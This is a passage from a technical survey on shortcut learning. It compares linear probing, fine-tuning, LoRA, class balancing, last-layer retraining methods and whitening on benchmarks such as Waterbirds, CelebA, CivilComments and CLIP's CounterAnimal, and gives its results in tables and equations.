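When the digits in the test images still matched, full fine-tuning scored at least 97.9% at every correlation level. When the correlation was complete, randomizing the digits lowered the fine-tuned network's score by 71 points and the linear probe's by 18. Both started from the same network and used the same data, so this is good evidence that fine-tuning can make a model much more dependent on a shortcut.

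LP-FT did best at 95%, where the training set still had a fair number of counterexamples. At 99% and 100% it did slightly worse than linear probing. The second stage evidently improves the features when there are enough counterexamples, and otherwise makes the network rely more on the digit.

This test probably favours linear probing, though. A network pretrained on ImageNet has learned a lot about birds and trucks but probably little about digits, so the picture may be easier to read from the frozen representation even though it is the more complex feature. Backgrounds, unlike digits, are common in ImageNet. On Waterbirds, Darbinyan and colleagues' linear classifier on a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50 scored 60.2% on the worst group, while Kirichenko and colleagues' fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 scored 74.9%. The training details differ, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction would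 be surprising if linear probing were generally safer.

Linear classifiers also have their own simplicity bias. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* tries to reduce it by rescaling the representation before training the classifier.

On ordinary datasets, Trivedi and colleagues found that no method was consistently best. After training on CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on STL by more than three points. Kumar and colleagues had found the reverse with a similar network, so the ranking can depend on training details. On DomainNet, fine-tuning scored 45.2% on the shifted images, compared with 80.1% for linear probing. It also did much worse on new sketches (76.1% against 89.1%), despite high training accuracy. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model learned a shortcut, although ordinary overfitting to a small training set would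 produce the same pattern.

They then tried to make the linear probe itself less prone to simple features, in three ways:

- Virtual adversarial training nudges each representation in the direction that changes the prediction most, and penalizes the change.
- Uncertainty-driven perturbation nudges each representation towards the point where the classifier is least certain, and trains on the result.
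- A "soup" trains several sparse probes together and averages their weights, in the hope that they use different features.

The soup is a form of classifier diversification that takes little compute. On the images with digits, fine-tuning from any of these probes beat ordinary LP-FT by at least 2 points and full fine-tuning by at least 20. The gains on real data were small. The modified versions averaged 88.5% to 89.0% on the two shifted test sets for CIFAR-10, compared with 86.8% for LP-FT and 87.5% for full fine-tuning. On Living17 and DomainNet, they hardly differed from LP-FT.

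Trivedi and colleagues recommend making these changes during the probing stage. If the first probe already fits the data with the simple feature, fine-tuning starts with a low loss, and the gradients may no longer push the network towards the complex feature. Qiu and colleagues' analysis of the weakened learning signal suggests the same.

### Class balance and model size

The results of full fine-tuning also depend heavily on how often the network trains on each class. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, using BERT and ConvNeXt-V2, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The larger class outnumbers the smaller by 3.31 to 1 in Waterbirds, 5.71 to 1 in CelebA and 7.85 to 1 in the merged version of CivilComments. Balancing the classes requires only class labels, which every training set has.

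Classes can be balanced by upsampling, which draws examples of the smaller class more often, or by upweighting, which multiplies their loss. On CelebA and CivilComments, both methods raised worst-group accuracy at first, but it collapsed with further training and ended no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. With upsampling on CelebA, the network trains on each blond man 5.71 times as often as on each dark-haired person, and it can memorize the 1,387 blond men instead of learning to recognize blond hair on men.

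Subsetting avoids the repetition by discarding examples of the larger class until the two classes are the same size. This helps on CelebA, where it keeps every blond man and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to about 2.9%. It hurts on Waterbirds because the larger class is landbirds, and cutting that class by a factor of 3.31 leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

LaBonte and colleagues propose a mixture of the two approaches, discarding some of the larger class and then upsampling the smaller one. The best settings gave a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on Waterbirds and 77.6% on CivilComments, both with a mixture, and 74.1% on CelebA with subsetting. They could choose these settings without group labels by picking whichever had the highest worst-class accuracy. The CivilComments figure is close to the 78.8% that Izmailov and colleagues obtained with BERT and DFR, which needs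 group labels. On the two image datasets, DFR with a ResNet-50 scored 10 to 15 points higher.

The benefit of a larger model also depends on balancing. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With suitable balancing, increasing model size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points for models that fit every training example, and by up to 40 points for models that didn't. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, larger models did no better or did worse, most severely on CivilComments. On Waterbirds, balancing improved how ResNets' worst-group accuracy changed with size, whether the researchers trained only the last layer or the whole network. These models are small by current standards, but the results suggest that scale alone may not explain a gain or a failure.

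After balancing the classes, LaBonte and colleagues measured how widely each group's representations spread along their most variable direction. Within a class, the minority group's representations almost always spread more widely than the majority group's, and the class with the largest ratio of minority to majority spread usually had the largest accuracy gap between groups. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that equal class counts do not make a fine-tuned network represent all groups equally well.

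### Feature strength in language models

Linear probing and fine-tuning can lead a language model to classify by different features. Researchers tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with 37 features of text such as language, formality, capital letters and whether a passage contains lies. They trained classifiers on data in which two features were completely correlated. For example, one class contained only Spanish code and the other only English prose. They then tested the classifiers on Spanish prose and English code. When they fine-tuned the model on this pair, it classified by language.

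The researchers repeated this for 663 pairs of features, with the correlation running in both directions, and gave each feature a strength, much like a chess rating. The difference between two strengths predicts which feature the classifier will follow and by how much. When they left out one pair at a time and used the rest to predict which feature the classifier would follow, they were right in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 96.5% for a linear probe on the model's activations averaged over the passage.

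A short calculation explains the probe's choices. Suppose that each passage has the representation

$$z = m + a\,\delta_A + b\,\delta_B$$

where $a$ and $b$ are 1 or −1 depending on the two features, and $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the directions in which the features move the representation. In training, $a$ always equals $b$, so the class averages are $m + (\delta_A + \delta_B)$ and $m - (\delta_A + \delta_B)$. A simple probe measures position along the line between them. For a passage with $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, its score is

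$$(\delta_A - \delta_B)^\top(\delta_A + \delta_B) = \lVert\delta_A\rVert^2 - \lVert\delta_B\rVert^2$$

The probe therefore relies on whichever feature moves the representation further, and the measurements fit this well. This may also explain why Trivedi and colleagues' linear probe relied more on the picture than on the digit.

Fine-tuning produced a different ranking. The rank correlation between the two sets of strengths was 0.63, which the researchers call weak. Short planted strings, for example, were much stronger under fine-tuning than their effect on the average activation would suggest. But some of the disagreement comes from which activations the probe uses. In three other language models, probes on the last token, just before the model answers, correlated with Qwen's fine-tuning ranking at 0.86 to 0.89. Probes on activations averaged over the passage correlated at 0.65 to 0.71.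 The choice of activations may therefore matter as much as the choice between probing and fine-tuning.

The researchers also added an instruction naming the feature they wanted, such as the number of figures in the passage. After fine-tuning with this instruction, the model moved towards the named feature in the large majority of cases. The averaged probe barely moved, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model represented it. Exaggerating the weaker feature shifted the log-odds by 3.7 on average for fine-tuning and 0.22 for the probe.

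Fine-tuning was not reliable by default either. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest features under both methods, so a classifier meant to detect them would tend to learn whatever else distinguished the training examples. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave the same answer to nearly every input. With a 27-billion-parameter model, these safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning, and naming the feature worked even for lying.

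Adding a third combination of the two features to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, led to correct answers on the fourth combination in 69% of pairs, but failed when one feature was much stronger than the other. An AI system did most of this work. The human author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

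### Low-rank adaptation and newer models

Many developers now use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which falls between linear probing and full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix and learns a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, a rank-8 correction requires training 16,384 numbers instead of about a million. LoRA can change the representation, but only in a few directions per matrix.

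It is tempting to expect this restriction to preserve good features and keep shortcuts out. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* gives a reason to doubt the second part. It treats the LoRA update as a sum over training examples, each contributing a task part and a shortcut part:

$$\Delta W \propto \sum_i \left(g_i^{\text{task}} + g_i^{\text{shortcut}}\right)$$

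The split is a modelling assumption. If it is roughly right, a shortcut present in most examples pushes the weights in a similar direction each time, so even a low-rank correction can encode the shortcut.

Comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning have mostly measured fairness or overall accuracy, which give only indirect evidence about shortcuts. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu et al., 2024) compared the two methods on two vision transformers and two 7-billion-parameter language models, Llama-2 and Mistral. LoRA sometimes increased bias between subgroups, but with no consistent pattern, and *FairLoRA* (2024) reports the same for vision models. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) found instead that lower ranks widened the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups, possibly because a very low-rank update cannot learn what the minority examples require.

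The results on accuracy are also mixed. In *LARGO* (2025), full fine-tuning of a small vision transformer beat LoRA on shifted images by about 3 points on DomainNet (33.4% against 30.3%) and 2.6 on ImageNet. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), the two were equivalent at classifying unsafe prompts (84.5% for LoRA and 84.1% for full fine-tuning), but only after tuning the learning rates, which raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.9 points. Differences of two or three points between the methods may therefore reflect tuning.

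LP-FT has also had mixed results. It beat full fine-tuning and distorted features less in *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), which studies many users adapting a shared model to their own data. But *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) finds it generally ineffective for vision transformers when there is little target data.

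In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), plain fine-tuning of DINOv2 beat all earlier robustness methods on Waterbirds and MetaShift, two tests with changed surroundings, but fine-tuning the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet did not. In the harder task of naming bird species, a DINOv2 model scored 91.6% on ordinary photographs but 68.4% when the backgrounds changed. A model that had the background masked out in advance scored 88.8%, so despite its better pretraining, the DINOv2 model still relied considerably on the background as a shortcut.

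The other result comes from *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), which examines a model trained on chest X-rays. One of its attention heads, components that select which parts of an image to combine, focused on annotations in the corner of the X-ray. It did so on 61.5% of images before fine-tuning and 62.5% after full fine-tuning, including 121 of the 123 images affected at first. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may entrench the shortcut, but the percentages imply a test set of 200 images and a net increase of two, so the evidence that the shortcut persisted is much stronger than the evidence that it increased.

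### When each method is safer

Linear probing is the safer choice when the pretrained representation makes the core feature more prominent than the shortcut and the task data contain few or no counterexamples. Trivedi and colleagues' images meet both conditions. Linear probing is also a reasonable default when the main concern is a large change in style or surroundings, although LP-FT usually does at least as well in that case given enough data.

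Full fine-tuning is safer when the frozen features are inadequate, as BERT's were on MultiNLI. It is also better for removing a shortcut learned in pretraining, provided the new data are balanced, as Salman and colleagues found with the yellow square. Fine-tuning a language model also lets developers name the intended feature in the prompt.

The number of weights that change during adaptation is by itself a poor guide to how much a model relies on shortcuts. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, concludes that this reliance depends on what the adaptation encourages the model to keep or suppress. It cites pathology models that became more robust to differences between scanners and laboratories after full fine-tuning with an objective designed for that purpose.

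Training only a small head can also work if its objective targets the shortcut. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) remove from CLIP's image features the directions that correspond to the class names, so a classifier trained on the remainder has to rely mostly on shortcuts. They use this classifier's predictions to infer each training image's group, train a second classifier to predict the groups, and combine the second classifier's weights into a classifier for the original labels. The method trains less than 0.01% of the parameters and uses no group labels in training. They report better average worst-group accuracy than earlier methods.

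## What data and labels last-layer retraining needs

A new last layer takes minutes to fit, but DFR also needs someone to label held-out examples by group. That person has to know what the shortcut is and search through many images to find examples of rare groups. In data like the Waterbirds training set, only one image in 86 shows a waterbird on land. To find 100 of them, someone would have to check the backgrounds of about 2,000 waterbirds, or about 8,600 images if nobody had labelled the birds either.

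A developer who has identified the shortcut and collected these labels has much less need for feature diversification. Last-layer retraining is a stronger alternative to diversification if it also works with few or no group labels.

### Labelling a few selected examples

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, proposed selective last-layer finetuning, or SELF, to reduce the labelling needed. In its most reliable version, they train a network by ERM and keep a copy from early in training. They run the early copy and the final network on unlabelled held-out examples and rank the examples by how much their predicted probabilities differ. A person labels the class of the top-ranked examples, sometimes as few as 20. They then fine-tune the last layer on these examples, starting from its existing weights.

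Networks tend to fit simple patterns early, so the two copies should disagree most about examples in which the shortcut and the core feature conflict. The worst groups did make up a larger share of the selected examples than of the whole held-out set. The disagreements are informative whichever copy relies more on the shortcut. This holds on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls during training and the early copy is therefore more robust.

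The table gives worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50 on the image datasets and BERT on the text datasets. The ERM baseline balances the classes and also trains on the held-out data.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| SELF, random examples | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| SELF, misclassified examples | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
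| SELF, disagreements | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Selecting examples by disagreement comes within about three points of DFR on every dataset, using less than 3% of the held-out class labels. Selecting misclassified examples requires class labels for the whole held-out set and performs poorly on CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that misclassified examples are often the hardest or noisiest, while disagreement selects those for which the network's predictions are most uncertain.

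The random version does surprisingly well, so it is hard to tell how much the selection contributes. Its CelebA score varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. For every version of SELF, LaBonte and colleagues also used group labels on the other half of the validation set to choose settings such as the number of examples. They report that 1% of those labels is enough, but someone still has to know the shortcut to provide them.

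### Balancing classes instead of groups

LaBonte and colleagues also tried retraining with no group labels, even for choosing settings. They used all the held-out data reserved for retraining and drew each class equally often. On average, this reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% when they left the classes unbalanced.

The results differ widely between datasets, and the composition of the held-out data explains much of the difference. The table shows worst-group accuracy alongside the smallest group's share of the validation data, calculated from the group counts.

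| | Smallest group, unbalanced | Worst-group accuracy | Smallest group, classes balanced | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11.1% | 88.0% | 25.0% | 92.6% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 41.9% | 3.0% | 73.7% |
| CivilComments | 4.7% | 57.6% | 18.6% | 80.4% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 64.6% | 0.7% | 64.7% |

The method matches DFR on Waterbirds because the backgrounds in the validation set are already balanced, so balancing the classes balances the groups as well. That score is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work for a developer who doesn't know that backgrounds matter.

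On CivilComments, balancing the classes happens to bring each of the four groups fairly close to a quarter of the data, and accuracy is again close to DFR's. The classes in MultiNLI are already balanced, so balancing them changes nothing. On CelebA, blond men still make up only 3% of the data, and accuracy stays 13 points below DFR's. That is still 32 points above unbalanced retraining, probably largely because balancing gives more weight to all blond people, and a classifier that rarely predicts "blond" will misclassify most blond men.

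A retraining set can help without being fully balanced. LaBonte and colleagues started with balanced sets and replaced some of the worst-group examples with others from the same class. On CelebA, for example, they went from 92 photographs per group to 23 blond men and 161 blond women, leaving the other two groups unchanged. Across the four datasets, the first quarter of the worst-group examples produced on average 67% of the total improvement over ordinary ERM.

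### An apparent free lunch

These experiments used extra held-out data. LaBonte and colleagues then asked whether a developer with only a training set should hold some of it back. They trained a network on 95% of the training set and retrained its last layer on the remaining 5%, with balanced classes in both steps. For comparison, they retrained the last layer on data the network had already trained on.

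| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the whole training set | 72.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| New last layer, data already used | 71.0% | 66.9% | 61.9% | 67.0% |
| New last layer, held-out data | 77.4% | 73.0% | 77.9% | 63.0% |

They called this a "free lunch" because accuracy rose on three datasets without additional data or labels. Accuracy fell on MultiNLI, where they suspect the network needed the held-out examples. The appendix describes the last row as the best of four ways of splitting the data, so its results may be slightly optimistic. The gains were puzzling because the two parts of the training set have the same group imbalance.

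Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, in which the representations of a class's training examples converge towards their average. Most examples in a class come from its majority group, so a last layer fitted to collapsed representations might ignore the minority. The representations of held-out examples would not have collapsed. A last layer fitted to them by gradient descent should slowly approach the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. Under some conditions, that classifier also has the best worst-group accuracy.

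To test this, they measured how much representations vary within classes compared with how much the class averages vary:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\text{tr}\left(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, the two matrices are the covariances within and between classes, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. This number would be zero under complete collapse. Calculating it exactly for a ResNet-50 would have needed 150 GiB of memory, so Hill and colleagues estimated it using random vectors.

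The number did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and it was similar on training and held-out data. The results did not support the other half of the hypothesis either. After ten times the usual number of steps, the retrained layer had still not reached the maximum-margin classifier. A group's smallest margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

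Hill and colleagues therefore rejected the hypothesis and tested group balance instead. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the ERM data and the held-out data, while keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data constant. Retraining gave a clear gain over ERM trained on all the data only when the held-out data was better balanced than the ERM data. They found the same with Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on the two image datasets.

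They also report the average correlation between the worst-group accuracies of retrained and ordinary networks, which is 0.93 on Waterbirds, above 0.99 on CivilComments, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA. The direct comparison is better evidence that the balance of the held-out data causes the gains, because these correlations don't establish that.

Last-layer retraining therefore beats ERM largely because the ERM baseline is weak. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes during ERM by upsampling, which leads to overfitting on CelebA and CivilComments. Retraining only the last layer with balanced classes avoids this because the features stay fixed. When Hill and colleagues left the classes unbalanced in both stages, retraining did not beat ERM by more than the variation between runs on any of the four datasets.

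Balance doesn't fully explain these results, though, because the two versions of retraining in the table had the same class balance and nearly the same group balance but scored 61.9% and 77.9% on CivilComments. Retraining helped only when the examples were new to the network, which agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' reason for using held-out data in DFR. The gain on Waterbirds also needs another explanation, since repeating the smaller class doesn't cause the same collapse there. That gain may be partly chance, because the ERM score of 72.6% has a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

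Hill and colleagues conclude that DFR probably sets an upper limit for last-layer methods that use no group labels. MultiNLI may be an exception, because equally sized groups aren't the best mixture for it. Its worst-group accuracy fell as they brought the groups close to equal size.

### Automatic feature reweighting

If the benefit comes mostly from better balance, a method can try to improve the balance without identifying the groups. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) does this by giving more weight to held-out examples on which the network does badly. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network by ERM on 80% of the training set and use the other 20% to retrain its last layer. (The lead author is Shikai Qiu, not the GuanWen Qiu who wrote *Complexity Matters* with Kuang and Goel.)

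Let $p_i$ be the probability that the trained network gives to the correct class of held-out example $i$. The weight of that example is

$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma p_j}}$$

where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$, and $\gamma \geq 0$ controls how strongly the method favours poorly predicted examples. With $\gamma = 0$, AFR reduces to class-balanced retraining. The new last layer $v$ then minimizes

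$$\sum_i \mu_i\, \ell(v; x_i, y_i) + \lambda \lVert v - \hat v \rVert_2^2$$

The second term keeps $v$ close to the original last layer $\hat v$, which limits overfitting and protects accuracy on the majority groups.

Suppose that $\gamma$ is 4.4 and that the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 when bird and background match and 0.3 when they don't. Before the adjustment for class size, a matching image gets a weight of $e^{-4.18} \approx 0.015$ and a mismatched one gets $e^{-1.32} \approx 0.27$, about 17 times as much. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set would then contribute as follows:

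| | Images | Share of the weight, $\gamma = 0$ | Share of the weight, $\gamma = 4.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 47.5% | 26% |
| Landbird on water | 37 | 2.5% | 24% |
| Waterbird on land | 11 | 2.5% | 24% |
| Waterbird on water | 211 | 47.5% | 26% |

Real predictions vary from image to image, so the balance is less exact. With $\gamma = 4.4$, Qiu and colleagues measured group shares of 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% on Waterbirds.

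The retraining data must again be new to the network. A fully trained network gives the correct class a probability near 1 on almost every training image, so example weights based on that probability would all be about the same. Just Train Twice avoids this by using a briefly trained network, but it then has to train another one from scratch. AFR uses an ordinary trained network and refits the last layer in less than a minute once the representations are stored. Qiu and colleagues report that AFR gets the best results on Waterbirds and MultiNLI among methods that train without group labels.

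However, Qiu and colleagues used group labels to choose $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, and the choice of $\gamma$ can matter a lot. In the example above, raising it to 10 would give the mismatched images about 97% of the weight, so the majority would have almost no influence on the new last layer. They found that AFR often helps without careful tuning and needs only a small labelled validation set, but a developer with no group labels can't check which settings are too extreme. AFR also gives large weights to mislabelled images, because a network that recognises the bird correctly will give the wrong label a low probability.

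### The simplicity bias of linear classifiers

All of these methods change the data used to fit the last layer. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the representation to counter the simplicity bias that linear classifiers have even when the features are fixed.

Representations vary much more between examples along some directions than along others. Take the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix as the directions, and let $\lambda_k$ be the variance along direction $k$. Whitening centres the data and rescales each direction to a variance of one, which also removes the correlations between the representation's coordinates. A classifier with weight $w_k$ on the original direction has weight $v_k = \sqrt{\lambda_k}\,w_k$ on the whitened one.

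When a linear classifier can separate the training examples, logistic regression with a very small penalty on $\lVert w \rVert^2$ approaches the maximum-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest $\lVert w \rVert^2$ among those that satisfy $y_i w^\top x_i \geq 1$ for every example. In whitened coordinates, the quantity it minimizes is

$$\lVert w \rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

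High-variance directions therefore add less to the sum. If the shortcut lies along a direction with variance 25 and the core feature along one with variance 1, then $v_k = 1$ adds 0.04 for the shortcut and 1 for the core feature, although both may separate the classes equally well once they are on the same scale. A larger penalty has the same effect, because it adds a multiple of the same sum to the loss. This is also consistent with the language-model probes that followed whichever feature moved the average activation further.

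Whitening before fitting changes the penalty to $\sum_k v_k^2$, so a direction's variance no longer affects it. This requires no group labels, even for tuning, because Holstege and colleagues choose the penalty strength by average accuracy over the classes. DFR instead rescales each number in the representation separately, which leaves the numbers correlated, so some directions still vary more than others.

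They tested this on representations from a fine-tuned ResNet-50 for images and a fine-tuned BERT for MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no rescaling and by 23.6 points over rescaling each number separately. It also gave a significant improvement on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Results were similar with a DINO vision transformer and DeBERTa-v3, except that on CelebA whitening did about as well as separate rescaling.

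Whitening also improved DFR and AFR on Waterbirds. It made no significant difference on the other datasets, probably because both methods had already reduced the classifier's reliance on high-variance directions. Combining whitening with NeuronTune, which deletes parts of the representation that are unusually active when the network makes mistakes, lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points.

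The method assumes that shortcuts have high variance. On MultiNLI, whitening moved the classifier towards lower-variance directions, but worst-group accuracy stayed about the same. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature and may be needed to classify some sentences. Whitening is also risky when there are about as many features as examples. Some directions then have almost no variance in the sample, and rescaling magnifies their noise until the classifier can use it to fit the labels. To prevent this, Holstege and colleagues adjust the estimated variances before rescaling.

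### When no example contradicts the shortcut

Holstege and colleagues' theorem shows how much a whitened classifier still depends on counterexamples. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and the shortcut's value $a$ equals $y$ with probability $\kappa$ and $-y$ otherwise. The correlation between them is $\rho = 2\kappa - 1$. The classifier receives

$$x_c = y + \text{noise} \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_s = s\,(a + \text{noise})$$

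along with many further numbers that are pure noise. Both noise terms have standard deviation $\sigma$, and $s$ sets the scale of the shortcut. Without whitening, a large enough $s$ makes the maximum-margin classifier rely on the shortcut and fit the exceptions using the irrelevant numbers. This resembles a network memorising the 56 waterbirds on land.

With whitening, as the numbers of examples and noise features grow together (with more noise features than examples), the weights approach

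$$w_c = \frac{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad s\,w_s = \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2}$$

Multiplying $w_s$ by $s$ puts the two weights on the same scale, and $s$ then drops out, so exaggerating the shortcut no longer makes the classifier use it more. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the formulas give these values:

| Shortcut matches the label | $\rho$ | Core weight | Shortcut weight, rescaled | Core minus shortcut |
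|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Approaching 100% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last column is the classifier's score for the correct class on a counterexample without noise. At 90% correlation, the core feature decides the answer easily. As the correlation approaches 100%, the two features cancel, and noise decides whether the classifier is right. (The theorem requires $\rho$ to be less than 1, so the last row is a limit.)

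This happens because, under complete correlation, the features are two equally noisy copies of the label, and the best classifier for the training data averages them. If the noise were unequal, the classifier would give more weight to the less noisy feature. With noise of 0.05 for the core feature and 0.1 for the shortcut, the same calculation gives weights of about 0.80 and 0.20. Swapping the noise levels would give the shortcut the larger weight, about 0.80.

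Pretraining could help here by making the core feature more reliable in the representation. This could explain why larger DINOv2 models mostly chose the animal over the setting in the completely correlated test with cats and dogs. But a developer can't tell from the training data which feature the classifier has used.

Reweighting can't help if the held-out examples come from the same completely correlated data. Balancing the classes leaves every waterbird on water. AFR still upweights poorly predicted images, but they are difficult for some other reason, such as blur or a wrong label. SELF can select only from those examples, and DFR has two empty groups. Le and colleagues faced this problem with skin lesions and had to paste coloured patches onto malignant images, which may have created a new shortcut.

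The case for feature diversification is strongest in this situation. If the pretrained representation contains the core feature, DivDis and D-BAT need only unlabelled counterexamples and a few labels, whereas reweighting cannot start without labelled counterexamples. The case is weaker at the milder correlations in the usual benchmarks, where LaBonte and colleagues note that DivDis and D-BAT do worse.

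## Shortcut reliance in current large models

Diversification is only worthwhile if current pretrained models still rely on shortcuts. Most of the evidence so far comes from ResNet-50 and BERT, which are small and old. Researchers have also tested larger models. The newest is Qwen-3.5-9B, a multimodal language model from 2026. A failure in one of these models doesn't show that a later or larger one would also fail.

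### CLIP and animal photographs

CLIP turns pictures and sentences into vectors. It gives a picture the label whose sentence, such as "A photo of a flamingo", has the most similar vector. This method, called zero-shot classification, needs no training on the task, so any reliance on a picture's background must come from pretraining.

To measure this reliance, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set named CounterAnimal. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, removed the poor ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 transformer pretrained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the LAION collection, and kept the animals for which the model's accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the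 highest-accuracy background form the easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background form the hard group. The test set contains 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 animals.

That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Across all the animals, its accuracy fell by 30.2 points on the hard photographs, more than for any other model in the paper. This drop is probably inflated, because the model's own mistakes determined which photographs count as hard, and some of those mistakes will have been due to chance. Wang and colleagues therefore leave out this architecture and this pretraining set when they study the effects of scale.

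Other CLIP models show smaller but still considerable drops. In the table, DFN is a collection that its makers filtered strictly for quality.

| CLIP model | Image-caption pairs | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN, 2 billion | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
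| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN, 2 billion | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

Using five times as much data from the same source barely changed the drop. Filtering the data reduced it by more than five points at both sizes. Increasing the model from the base size to bigG, the largest in the comparison, halved the drop. The filtered data helped the mid-sized ViT-L/14 as much as the extra parameters helped bigG.

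Networks trained with labels on ImageNet lost less accuracy, with a ViT-B/16 dropping by 10.0 points and a large ConvNext by 7.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that CounterAnimal captures shortcuts specific to CLIP's pretraining data. That may be right, but they also used CLIP's errors to choose the photographs, which would make CLIP look worse in any case. *From What to How* (2025) reports nearly the opposite ranking. CLIP resisted misleading images better than linear classifiers did, and those images included 50 artifacts already known from ImageNet. Each family of models apparently does worst on a test made from its own mistakes. In both papers, larger CLIP models do better.

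It is also unclear how much of the drop the background causes. A vulture in a tree may be harder to see than one in the sky, and every network that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard group. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects to sorting photographs by accuracy because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model relied on the animal or the background.

Wang and colleagues add a theoretical argument that CLIP's training objective does not protect against reliance on spurious features. In a linear model with one core feature and one spurious feature, they assume that the spurious feature almost always matches the label and takes up a large enough part of the image. CLIP's error is then at least about one half on images where the two features conflict. They also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object, with each kind shown on its own background colour in 80% of its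 pictures. Fine-tuning with CLIP's own objective was no more robust than ordinary full fine-tuning, even when the captions named the background colour.

### Naming the shortcuts in a linear probe

Zero-shot tests don't show what happens when someone adapts the model to a task. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau et al., 2024; ICLR 2026) introduces BEE, a method for finding the shortcuts that a linear probe has learned. BEE needs no counterexamples, so it can in principle find a shortcut that validation accuracy would never reveal.

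The method uses the fact that CLIP puts words and images in the same space, which means that one can compare a probe's weights directly with a phrase:

1. Set the starting weights $w_k^0$ for each class to CLIP's vector for the class name, such as "fire truck".
2. Train the probe on the task in the ordinary way, which moves the weights to $w_k$.
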